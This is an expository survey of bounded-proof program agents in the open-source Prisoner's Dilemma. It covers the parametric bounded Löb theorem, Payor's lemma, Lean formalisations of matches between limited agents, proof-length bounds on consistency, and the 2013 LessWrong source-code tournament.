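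Critch proved the version of Löb's theorem needed here in 2016, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the paper under a new title in 2019. The theorem applies to proof systems that can describe computable functions, write a number *k* with about log₂ *k* symbols, and introduce abbreviations during a proof. Textbook PA represents 5 as SSSSS0, so writing a trillion takes more than a trillion symbols. PA with binary numerals and abbreviations meets all three conditions. It proves the same sentences as textbook PA with shorter proofs, so we still call it PA.

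Let □ₙ*p* stand for "*p* has a proof of at most *n* characters". The argument uses three rules, each with a cost.

- **Combining proofs.** A proof of *p* → *q* with *a* characters and a proof of *p* with *b* characters give a proof of *q* with *a* + *b* + *c* characters, where *c* is a constant.
- **Special cases.** If PA proves in *N* characters that every number *k* has some property, then for each particular *k* there is a proof of about 2*N* + log₂ *k* characters, plus a constant.
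- **Proofs about proofs.** If *p* has a proof of *n* characters, then *e*(*n*) characters are enough to prove that it does.

Critch calls *e* the proof expansion function. He expects *e*(*n*) to be at most a fixed multiple of *n* in practical systems, because a program can check each line of a proof in time proportional to the length of the lines involved. Critch and colleagues assume this bound in their 2022 paper.

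**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that grows faster than *e* applied to any fixed multiple of log₂ *k*. Suppose PA proves that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then, for some threshold, PA proves that *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above it.

If *e*(*n*) is proportional to *n*, then *f* must grow faster than every multiple of log₂ *k*. The 2022 restatement requires only that *f*(*k*) eventually exceed *some* positive multiple of log₂ *k*, which is too weak. If *f*(*k*) were half of log₂ *k*, for example, no proof of a statement about *k* would fit into *f*(*k*) characters, because the digits of *k* alone would take more. The premise would then hold even for false statements. This slip does not affect the paper's results, where *f*(*k*) is either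 *k* or about half of *k*.

### Two DupocBots cooperate

Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with a copy of itself". If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, the program finds one and cooperates. PA can prove this from the program's text for every *k* at once, in the form □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*). The theorem's premise therefore holds with *f*(*k*) = *k*, so the two copies cooperate for every *k* above some threshold.

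The proof follows that of Löb's theorem, but limits the length of proof that each box refers to. It uses two limits, *s* and *m*, between log₂ *k* and *k*. If *e*(*n*) is proportional to *n*, we can take *s* = √*k* and *m* = *k*^(3/4). When *k* is a trillion, log₂ *k* is about 40, *s* is a million and *m* is a billion.

1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ for which PA proves ψ(*k*) ↔ (□ₛψ(*k*) → *p*(*k*)). One proof covers every *k*, so for each particular *k* the proof needs only on the order of log₂ *k* characters.
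2. Suppose □ₛψ(*k*). Combining that proof of ψ(*k*) with line 1 gives a proof of □ₛψ(*k*) → *p*(*k*) that is only slightly longer than *s*.
3. From the same supposition, there is also a proof of □ₛψ(*k*) itself. It takes at most *e*(*s*) characters, which is less than *m* once *k* is large.
4. Combining the proofs from lines 2 and 3 gives a proof of *p*(*k*) with little more than *s* + *m* characters. For large *k* this is less than *k*, so □ₖ*p*(*k*) holds, and *p*(*k*) follows from the program's text.
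5. We have now derived *p*(*k*) from □ₛψ(*k*). By line 1, this means that PA proves ψ(*k*) for all large *k*.
6. The proof so far is a single text that covers all large *k*. For each particular *k*, ψ(*k*) therefore has a proof with on the order of log₂ *k* characters. This is less than *s* when *k* is large, so □ₛψ(*k*) holds.
7. *p*(*k*) follows from lines 5 and 6.

A single proof of cooperation also covers all large *k*. The version for a particular *k* gets longer only because *k* has more digits, while the limit on proof length grows in proportion to *k*, so the proof fits once *k* is large enough.

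Critch sees this match as a challenge to causal decision theory, which judges an action by the effects it causes. If two limited FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment, neither could gain a point by printing D, even though neither answer can cause the other. A limited FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent cooperates, so no agent can defect against it while it cooperates.

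### How large the limit must be

The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Critch and colleagues pose an exercise about CupodBot with *k* = 10¹², but their theorem does not establish that a trillion characters are enough.

In 2026, Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the shortest proof of *p* can be than a given proof of □*p* → *p*. An upper bound with explicit constants would, in his words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". For a particular proof system, someone also has to show that PA can prove the comparisons between budgets in lines 3, 4 and 6. It is not enough for them to be true, because those lines are steps in a PA proof. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific agents, and tabulating the smallest *k* at which they cooperate.

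### How long the search takes

DupocBot(*k*) goes through texts in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues acknowledge an earlier objection that this running time might rule out the whole approach.

They answer that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they find it in a fraction of a second. Practical proof software also uses rules of thumb to find proofs much faster than an alphabetical search. However, the proof depends on details of both programs, so a program that must deal with many different opponents cannot be written with the right proof already in it.

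Searching in a better order does not help when there is no proof. Against DefectBot, DupocBot(*k*) has to try every text of up to *k* characters before it defects. A programmer could make it give up earlier, but then it might miss a proof. The implication □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) would no longer follow from the program's text, so the argument for cooperation would have to use a smaller limit that the search is sure to cover.

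### Different programs with different limits

Critch's paper also proves that limited agents can cooperate when their programs and limits differ. Any proof about an opponent must mention the opponent's program, so a long program may need a long proof. An agent therefore gets a basic limit *k* plus an allowance *G*(*l*), where *l* is the length of the opponent's program. Critch calls an agent *G*-fair if PA proves that it cooperates whenever the opponent's cooperation has a proof of length at most *k* + *G*(*l*).

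If *G* grows fast enough, any two such agents cooperate when both their basic limits exceed some threshold. The paper's condition is *G*(*l*) > 6*f*(2ˡ), where *f*(*k*) grows faster than *e* applied to any multiple of log₂ *k* but slower than *k*. If *e*(*n*) is proportional to *n*, then *f*(*k*) = (log₂ *k*)² qualifies, and the allowance must exceed 6*l*² characters. For an opponent whose program is 1,000 characters long, that is more than 6 million characters.

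The result gives limited agents much of the robustness that unlimited FairBots have. Two *G*-fair programs can cooperate even if they are written in different languages and use different methods to decide, as long as PA can prove that each rewards provable cooperation. But the threshold depends on the pair of agents, so the theorem does not give one limit that works for all opponents.

### Agents that check a conditional

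Critch and colleagues apply the theorem to several other agents. Swapping C and D in the argument for two DupocBots shows that two CupodBots defect against each other when *k* is large, as their unlimited versions do.

CIMCIC (cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation) searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When two copies play each other, a proof that both cooperate can be turned into a proof of this conditional by adding a few lines. If those lines take *c* characters and *k* is at least 2*c*, a proof of mutual cooperation with at most *k*/2 characters leaves enough room for them. The theorem then applies with *f*(*k*) equal to *k*/2, rounded down, so the two copies cooperate. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because if it cooperates, it has proved the conditional, so its opponent cooperates too.

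DIMCID (defect if my cooperation implies defection) searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. It is meant to avoid exploitation, but it defects far too often. Any proof that DIMCID defects can be extended to a proof of the conditional, because a conditional with a false first half is true. DIMCID's defection is therefore self-fulfilling, as the theorem requires, so against any fixed opponent it defects once *k* is large enough. Critch and colleagues say in a footnote that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other, but Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) refute this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

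The next table compares the 2022 results with the outcomes for the unlimited versions of the same agents, calculated on the chain of worlds. Without a limit, DupocBot is FairBot and CupodBot is the agent U from the previous section. Unlimited CIMCIC always acts as FairBot does, and unlimited DIMCID always defects.

| Match | Limited agents, large *k* (2022) | Unlimited versions |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot against DupocBot | C, C | C, C |
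| CupodBot against CupodBot | D, D | D, D |
| CIMCIC against CIMCIC | C, C | C, C |
| DupocBot against CIMCIC | C, C | C, C |
| DIMCID against DIMCID | D, D | D, D |
| CupodBot against DIMCID | D, D | D, D |
| DupocBot against CupodBot | open, conjectured D, C | D, C |
| CupodBot against CIMCIC | open | C, D |
| DupocBot against DIMCID | open | D, D |

The limited and unlimited agents agree wherever Critch and colleagues have a proof. All six of those outcomes are self-fulfilling, which is the case the theorem covers. The match between DupocBot and CupodBot is different because CupodBot cooperates only if its search fails, so DupocBot would need a short proof of that failure to cooperate too. For the unlimited versions, no proof of the failure exists, which settles the match. For the limited versions, one does exist, but whether DupocBot can find it depends on how long it has to be.

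Critch and colleagues also consider a DupocBot that randomises. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one. For large *k* and *q* of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random choices are independent. With *q* = 0.9, these figures are 0.8 and 0.81.

### The ten open problems

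The 2022 paper poses ten open problems, given here in its order.

1. Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself, instead of using the auxiliary sentence "if this sentence is provable, then *p*".
2. Find conditions under which a population that contains DupocBots evolves until every agent rewards cooperation that is easy to verify.
3. Determine how DupocBot and CupodBot act against each other.
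4. Write a DupocBot with an efficient proof search in existing proof software, and find out whether two copies cooperate on an ordinary computer.
5. Determine how CupodBot and CIMCIC act against each other.
6. Determine how DupocBot and DIMCID act against each other.
7. Extend the parametric theorem to a version of GL that keeps track of proof lengths.
8. Use that logic to extend the klao/provability program, so that it also calculates how long a proof each agent needs.
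9. Find out whether a limited PrudentBot exists.
10. Build an agent for a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The agent should aim for mutual cooperation first and for mutual defection if that fails.

Duclaux and colleagues have since answered several of these, including the third for their own proof system.

Problems 7 to 9 are the most relevant to the 2014 claim. In 2016, Critch suggested that every theorem of GL might have a limited counterpart. In 2022, he and his colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to establish limited versions of all modal agents, though they still found the approach highly promising. A solution to problem 7 would come closest to a general proof, without which each match needs its own argument.

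The first problem has a more practical motive. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that have inspected each other's rules and staff. Each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. The institutions could sign a statement that predicts their cooperation and cites the inspection records as evidence. The prediction would come true because both sides could read and verify it. Such a statement would be easier to justify if a proof of Löb's theorem could refer to itself in the same way. The institutional case is an analogy, since the theorem is about formal proofs, not how well people understand an organisation.

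### Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presents a shorter route to cooperation that uses a lemma by James Payor.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*.

Suppose PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. It then proves each of the following.

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is a tautology.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), by putting line 1 in a box and distributing the box over the first arrow.
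3. □*x* → *x*, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□*x* → *x*), by putting line 3 in a box.
5. *x*, from line 4 and the assumption.

The lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem could not, since Löb's theorem gives *x* directly from line 3. Its advantage is a simpler proof, which needs no self-referential auxiliary sentence and never uses the rule □*p* → □□*p*. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic to prove cooperation with the lemma, compared with about 18 when starting with a proof of Löb's theorem. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that, because the proof needs so few assumptions, the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, a broad class that includes GL.

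Let E be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates". Each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E, that is, if it can prove that everyone will cooperate if there is a proof that they will. PA then proves □(□E → E) → E from the members' programs, and E follows by the lemma. Critch states the result for three agents, which may use different extensions of PA. If they do, □E means that all three systems prove E.

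Critch's follow-up, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, calls a group trustworthy if □E → E holds for it. Each member cooperates once it verifies that the group is trustworthy. FairBots can also cooperate in groups if each requires a proof that all the others cooperate, but Critch notes that the proof is longer and involves more nested reasoning.

For two players, the corresponding agent A cooperates with B exactly when PA proves □[A cooperates] → [B cooperates]. A reader's comment on Critch's post shows that PA proves this exactly when it proves that B cooperates. So A acts as FairBot does, and any advantage over FairBot must come from shorter proofs.

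The lemma may also help agents that work with probabilities instead of proofs. Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief, but *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proposes that a version of Payor's lemma holds. It says the result may be "too good to be true" and asks readers to check the mathematics.

### Payor's lemma with limited proofs

Payor's lemma looks well suited to limited agents because it avoids the rule □*p* → □□*p*, which requires much longer proofs. In the proof for two DupocBots, this rule raises a limit of *s* characters to *e*(*s*). Suppose we put a short limit *s* on the inner box of the lemma and a long limit *l* on the outer one. Line 2 then turns a proof of *x* with *s* characters into a proof of □ₛ*x* → *x* with only a little more than *s* characters. The long limit must be large enough for this proof and for the proof of line 3, whose length grows only with the number of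 digits in the limits.

When a reader asked Critch about limited proofs, he said he currently believed a version of this kind, with short, medium and long proofs, but had not yet written out the calculations precisely.

The limits also introduce a new risk. Suppose one member of the group is DefectBot. E is then false, but "if E has a proof of at most *s* characters, then E" is true because E has no such proof. Another reader worried that the agents would cooperate just because E has no such proof. Payor replied that an unlimited agent never does, because PA cannot prove that E is unprovable. But PA can prove that E has no proof of at most *s* characters, and if PA's proof of this fits within *l* characters, a limited agent cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0 points.

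Payor suggests a different limited agent, A, which assumes that its own cooperation is slightly harder to prove than the statement it checks. A looks for a proof, *i* characters long for some *i* up to its limit, of this statement: if A's cooperation has a proof of at most *i* + *C* characters, where *C* is a constant, then the opponent cooperates. If A finds such a proof, it cooperates, and citing that proof is enough to prove that it does. Payor argues that this adds only *C* characters, so A's cooperation has a proof of at most *i* + *C* characters and the opponent cooperates too.

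This safety argument depends on the allowance *C*. Critch earlier estimated that the length needed to prove that a proof exists is proportional to the length of that proof. Under that estimate, a constant allowance would be too small for long proofs, and A would need one that grows with *i*.

The design needs no version of Löb's theorem to cooperate with DupocBot(*n*). If A's cooperation has a proof that fits within *n* characters, DupocBot(*n*) finds it and cooperates. A can prove this in a few steps from DupocBot(*n*)'s text, so A cooperates. For large *n*, the proof that A cooperates fits within *n* characters, so DupocBot(*n*) cooperates too. Payor claims, without proof, that two agents of his own design also cooperate with each other if both limits are large enough, and that both defect otherwise.

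## Machine-checked proofs of matches between limited agents

Hand-written arguments about limited agents are easy to get wrong. For example, Duclaux and colleagues refuted the 2022 claim about DIMCID and CooperateBot. In 2026, three projects rewrote parts of the theory in Lean, the proof assistant in which Saitou and Noguchi proved Solovay's theorem.

Lean is a proof assistant. An author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions as written and from Lean's axioms. The kernel does not check whether the definitions describe the agents the author had in mind. If someone swapped C and D by mistake when defining DupocBot, Lean would still accept valid proofs, but the theorems would be about a different player.

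Lean also lets users add their own axioms or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so readers need to know whether a theorem depends on either. Some projects automate this check. In *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, the build fails if any of 56 declarations starts to depend on an unlisted axiom or an unfinished proof.

### Three formalisations

ModalAgents, by A. M. Berns, covers the unlimited agents of Barasz and colleagues. Duclaux and colleagues call it the earlier work closest to their own, but note that it has no proof lengths and no evaluator, the component that defines what a program does when it runs. ModalAgents therefore covers agents such as FairBot and PrudentBot but not DupocBot(*k*).

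*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives hand-written Lean proofs of how nine limited agents, each a program, act against each other. The nine programs make 45 pairs, counting each program's match with itself. The project also has a pipeline of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a theorem with a Lean proof. Without human help, the pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes. People had already proved these theorems, so the test is only weak evidence of how the pipeline would do on a match whose outcome nobody knows.

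Duclaux and colleagues' own formalisation has about 159,000 lines of Lean and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The team designed the definitions and the theorem statements, and language models from Anthropic's Claude family wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a theorem's validity does not depend on whether a person or a language model wrote its proof. A person still needs to read the ten definitions that matter, including those of the length of a proof and of what it means for a program to play an action. The project relies on an existing Lean library of logic by Saitou and Noguchi, adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones, and leaves no proof unfinished.

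The rule for proofs about proofs accounts for about 96,000 of the lines. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of the new proof is proportional to the length *n* of the original, but Duclaux and colleagues prove a bound that grows like the 16th power of *n*. This bound is still enough to show that two copies of DupocBot(*k*) cooperate for large *k*, because the argument applies the rule only to proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

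The weaker bound raises the value of *k* at which the argument starts to work. Those short proofs must be longer than log₂ *k*, and the 16th power of their length must stay below *k*. For a limit of a trillion symbols, log₂ *k* is about 40, and 40¹⁶ is about 4 × 10²⁵. The proved bound therefore cannot establish that this limit is enough, though the rule may require far fewer symbols than the bound allows.

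Duclaux and colleagues proved all of these results without running the agents, since each search, they note, is finite but impractical to complete. Some of their theorems hold for every limit *k*, such as the one that DupocBot(*k*) defects against DefectBot. Others hold only above a threshold that nobody has calculated. For example, they show that DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with CooperateBot by proving that a suitable proof exists, without finding its length.

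### DupocBot against CupodBot

The third open problem of 2022 was to determine how DupocBot(*k*) and CupodBot(*k*) act against each other. Swapping C and D in one program's text gives the other, so Critch and colleagues considered an argument from symmetry. They found a gap in it, because the swap does not exchange C and D inside the part that checks proofs. If the proof system writes C as 0 and D as 1, for instance, swapping the actions in a proof may produce a longer proof or no proof at all.

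Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. Their system S is PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1. The axiom does not fix which is which, and S also has as an axiom the version with the two symbols exchanged.

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two action symbols throughout. PA's own axioms do not contain them, the rules of logic treat them alike, and the extra axiom turns into its other version. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence with exactly the same number of symbols.
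2. Exchange C and D throughout DupocBot(*k*), including in the sentence it tries to prove. The new program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. This is CupodBot(*k*).
3. A program and its exchanged version search for exchanged sentences with the same limit, so by step 1 both searches succeed or both fail. If X cooperates with Y, then exchanged X defects against exchanged Y, and the other way round.
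4. Exchanging both players in the match between DupocBot(*k*) and CupodBot(*k*) gives the same match with the players in reverse order. So CupodBot(*k*) must play the opposite of whatever DupocBot(*k*) plays.
5. DupocBot(*k*) never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Therefore DupocBot(*k*) defects and CupodBot(*k*) cooperates.

Step 3 needs some care because a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by its code number, and a number contains no action symbols to exchange. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program with an expression that contains the symbols. They take the smaller of the code numbers of the program and its exchanged version, and the expression rebuilds the required program from that number, using the two action symbols to fill in its moves. Exchanging the symbols in the expression for DupocBot(*k*) gives the expression for CupodBot(*k*).

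The argument uses no estimate of proof length, so it holds for every *k*, even when the limit is too small to allow any useful proof. Critch and colleagues had conjectured the result only for large *k*. But the argument settles the problem only for S and similarly symmetric systems. For the unlimited versions of the two agents, three worlds of the chain were enough to find the same outcome.

Both players must also have the same limit, since otherwise exchanging them produces a different match. Unequal limits can also change the outcome. Suppose CupodBot has limit *k* and DupocBot has a much larger limit *j*. The sentence "DupocBot(*j*) defects against CupodBot(*k*)" contains the digits of *j*, so once *j* has more than *k* digits, no proof of the sentence fits into *k* symbols, and CupodBot(*k*) cooperates. If *j* is also large enough for a proof to include a complete record of CupodBot(*k*)'s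 failed search, DupocBot(*j*) can prove that CupodBot(*k*) cooperates, so it cooperates too. This cannot happen without limits, because PA never proves that the unlimited CupodBot cooperates with FairBot.

### Proving that a search has failed

When the limits are equal, a record of the opponent's failed search is far too long for DupocBot to find. A shorter proof that the search fails might still exist. Duclaux and colleagues use a self-contradicting program, AntiBot, to show that such a proof does not always fit within the search's own limit.

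AntiBot searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false. S proves only true sentences, so there is no such proof, and AntiBot defects. A proof within *k* symbols that the search fails would also show, within *k* symbols, that AntiBot defects, so a failed search doesn't always have a proof of its failure within its own limit.

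This matters whenever one program cooperates only because its search has failed and the other needs to prove that the first cooperates. CupodTrollBot(*k*) is an example. It searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent's text is identical to CupodBot(*k*)'s, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot(*k*), the sentence it tries to prove is false, so it cooperates for every *k*. DupocBot(*k*) cooperates only if it can prove, within *k* symbols, that CupodTrollBot(*k*)'s search fails. Nobody knows whether it can. If it can, both cooperate; if not, DupocBot(*k*) defects and exploits CupodTrollBot(*k*).

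The difficulty comes from the way CupodTrollBot is written. Suppose another program compares its opponent's text with CupodBot(*k*)'s character by character and defects only if they match. It makes the same moves as CupodTrollBot against DupocBot and CupodBot when *k* is large. But a short calculation proves that it cooperates with DupocBot(*k*), so DupocBot(*k*) cooperates too. Critch and colleagues describe DupocBot as rewarding "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation the opponent can verify with a short proof. CupodTrollBot may cooperate without being legible enough to be rewarded.

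### How long a proof of limited consistency must be

The match with CupodTrollBot leads to an open question about PA. PA has a short proof that DupocBot(*k*)'s text differs from CupodBot(*k*)'s. If PA also had a proof of at most *k* symbols that the texts are the same, the two proofs together would give a contradiction. So to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, DupocBot essentially has to prove that PA has no proof of a contradiction in up to about *k* symbols.

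We write ¬□ₙ⊥ for the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most *n* symbols". PA proves this sentence for each particular *n*. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) credits Harvey Friedman with the question of how long these proofs must be. In 1979, Friedman showed that they need at least *n*^ε symbols for some ε > 0, and asked whether a fixed power of *n* is always enough. Pudlák later proved that it is. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives both bounds for PA.

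*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains where the lower and upper bounds come from. The lower bound uses a sentence that is true exactly when it has no proof of at most *n* symbols, a construction much like AntiBot's. The upper bound relies on arithmetic's ability to define truth for sentences of limited complexity. PA can use such a definition to prove that every line of a sufficiently short proof is true, which rules out a contradiction without listing all the texts.

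The lower bound also implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved its own consistency, substituting any particular *n* into that general statement would give a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥. The proof would take only about log₂ *n* symbols, far fewer than the lower bound allows for large *n*.

We would need a more precise answer to settle the match with CupodTrollBot. DupocBot(*k*) stops at *k* symbols, so it cannot find a proof with 2*k* symbols, though logicians would usually ignore a factor of two. The known bounds leave a wide gap on both sides of *n*. Pudlák improved the lower bound to a multiple of *n*/log² *n* for a proof system with an extra rule for naming objects, but this is still less than *n* when *n* is large. The answer may even depend on how the proof system counts symbols.

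Duclaux and colleagues prove that if DupocBot(*k*) finds a proof that CupodTrollBot(*k*) cooperates, then for an *n* only slightly below *k*, S proves its own consistency up to *n* symbols in only slightly more than *k* symbols. Showing that the two programs cooperate would therefore require answering this question about proof lengths, which Duclaux and colleagues believe is open.

### Outcomes for eight programs

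Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes for a library of eight programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four simulate their opponent against simple programs and then choose a move.

- TitForTatBot does what its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
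- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies the opponent's move.

The table shows how the program on the left acts against the program at the top for all sufficiently large *k*. An asterisk marks an action that is still undetermined, and the entry shows what the program does if no proof of the failed search fits within the limit.

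| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **TitForTatBot** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| **DBot** | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **OBot** | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **EBot** | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
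| **DupocBot** | C | D | C | D* | D | D* | C | D |
| **CupodBot** | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

Of the 36 pairs, only DupocBot's matches with DBot and EBot are undetermined. Both opponents cooperate with DupocBot because it defects against DefectBot. To prove that they cooperate, DupocBot(*k*) has to prove that its own search against DefectBot would fail, again within *k* symbols. CupodBot does not have this problem because it needs no proof to cooperate. DBot and EBot both cooperate with it, so it never finds a proof that they defect, and it cooperates with both. However, DupocBot exploits CupodBot.

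Duclaux and colleagues also used these outcomes to study which programs players would choose, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. In some equilibria both players always defect, and in others both always cooperate. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The team then simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. When the team assumed instead that the undetermined proofs do fit, 959 populations did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. The simulations looked up each outcome in a table like this one instead of running proof searches.

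A larger table with 12 programs has 78 pairs, of which nine are undetermined. All nine involve DupocBot or CIMCIC, the table's only two programs that cooperate only after finding a proof. One is CupodBot against CIMCIC, the fifth open problem of 2022, which now depends on two questions about proof length. If CIMCIC finds the proof it needs, both cooperate. If it doesn't, CIMCIC defects, and CupodBot defects if it can prove that CIMCIC does and cooperates otherwise. The sixth problem, DupocBot against DIMCID, is settled. DIMCID defects against every program when *k* is large, so DupocBot defects too.

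### PrudentBot with limited proofs

The ninth open problem was whether a limited PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one that cooperates only if it finds two proofs of at most *k* symbols each, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This program always stops, but it may never cooperate with the opponents it was designed for.

Against DupocBot(*k*), the second proof has to show that DupocBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. The unlimited PrudentBot can prove this in PA+1. But all the programs in Duclaux and colleagues' library search for proofs in the same system S, so there is, in their words, "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget".

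The machine-checked proofs establish PrudentBot(*k*)'s actions against 14 programs, including itself. If the proofs about failed searches do not fit within *k* symbols, PrudentBot(*k*) defects against all 14. If they do fit, it cooperates with DupocBot, EBot, CIMCIC and itself.

Neither assumption reproduces all the results for unlimited agents. The unlimited PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, as its limited version does if the proofs fit. But FairBot defects against an unlimited version of DBot, because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot defects against DBot only if the proofs do not fit.

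PrudentBot could have a larger limit for its second search. By Pudlák's upper bound, a limit equal to some fixed power of *k* is enough to prove that DupocBot(*k*) defects against DefectBot. However, PrudentBot still could not prove this for a DupocBot with a much larger limit, just as any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with some WaitFairBot.

Another solution is to let the second search use PA+1, as the unlimited PrudentBot does. A length limit doesn't rule this out, although no program in the library works this way. PA+1 has an axiom that PA has no contradiction of any length, so it can prove the special case for length *k* in about log₂ *k* symbols. For large *k*, a proof that DupocBot(*k*) defects against DefectBot would then fit easily within the limit.

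The problem returns if the opponent also searches for proofs in PA+1, because PrudentBot would then have to prove that PA+1 has no short contradiction. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes a conjecture by Pudlák which implies that no fixed power of *k* bounds the length of the shortest such proofs in PA. Proving that a sufficiently weak theory has no short proofs of a stronger theory's limited consistency would be extremely hard, since Pudlák points out that it would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open conjecture. A PrudentBot could avoid these long proofs by using PA+2, but it would face the same problem against an opponent that also used PA+2.

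## Programs that have been run: simulation, tournaments and language models

Duclaux and colleagues proved their results without running the programs. In September 2026, Levine still listed a first run of two such programs as an open problem. The programs that people have run against each other decide by other means. Some run the opponent's code, and others ignore it.

### The tournament of 2013

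In 2013 Alex Mennen, who later studied modal agents in matching pennies, organised a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the online forum LessWrong. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a language in which programs can easily take apart and run other programs. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played every other program once. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if it had played against a defector.

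Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail, but it left one loophole. Two programs that defect against each other get 1 point each. If one of them runs out of time instead, it gets 0 while the defector still gets 1, which helps the defector in the ranking.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time. Luck played a large part, since three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader therefore ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. The original winner fell to third place with 34.95, behind the entries by Quinn (37.08) and selbram (36.15).

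Quinn's program used the loophole. It cooperated with the three programs that always cooperate. Against all others it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time. Selbram's program was meant to cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly, but it defected every time in the original tournament.

No entrant described a program that searched for proofs. Before the deadline, one participant had advised against writing one, because it would have to contain a theorem prover and also prove things about the opponent's prover. The closest entry was a variation on PrudentBot that tested its opponents by simulation. It crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's command for running code, which other simulators needed. It scored 25.

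Some entrants used a counter to prevent endless simulation. Such a program runs the opponent against a copy of itself whose counter is one lower. A copy whose counter has run out moves without simulating anything. Each copy's text therefore differs from the original's. The entrant BloodyShrimp exploited this with a program that recorded the opponent's length and defected if it changed. The program came fourth in the repeated tournament. This trick would not work on FairBot, which needs a proof of what the opponent does against FairBot itself, not an altered copy.

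An ideal FairBot would also have defected against the random players, because PA cannot prove that a program cooperates if it sometimes defects. But nobody entered a player like FairBot, so the tournament gives no evidence about whether proof-based players cooperate in practice. The scores depended mostly on the mix of entries, timing and programming errors, none of which are part of the theory of modal agents.

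### Simulation that ends by chance

In the discussion before the tournament, a participant posted a simulating program that needs no counter. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld (2018) developed the theory of this design in *Robust program equilibrium*, and later work calls the program εGroundedFairBot, or GroundedBot for short. Its text is the same at every level of simulation, so an opponent cannot tell by comparing texts whether it is in a simulation.

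Suppose two GroundedBots play each other. The first either cooperates at once or simulates the second, which then has the same two options. The probability of at least *n* simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the process ends with probability 1. The average number of programs run, including the first, is

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

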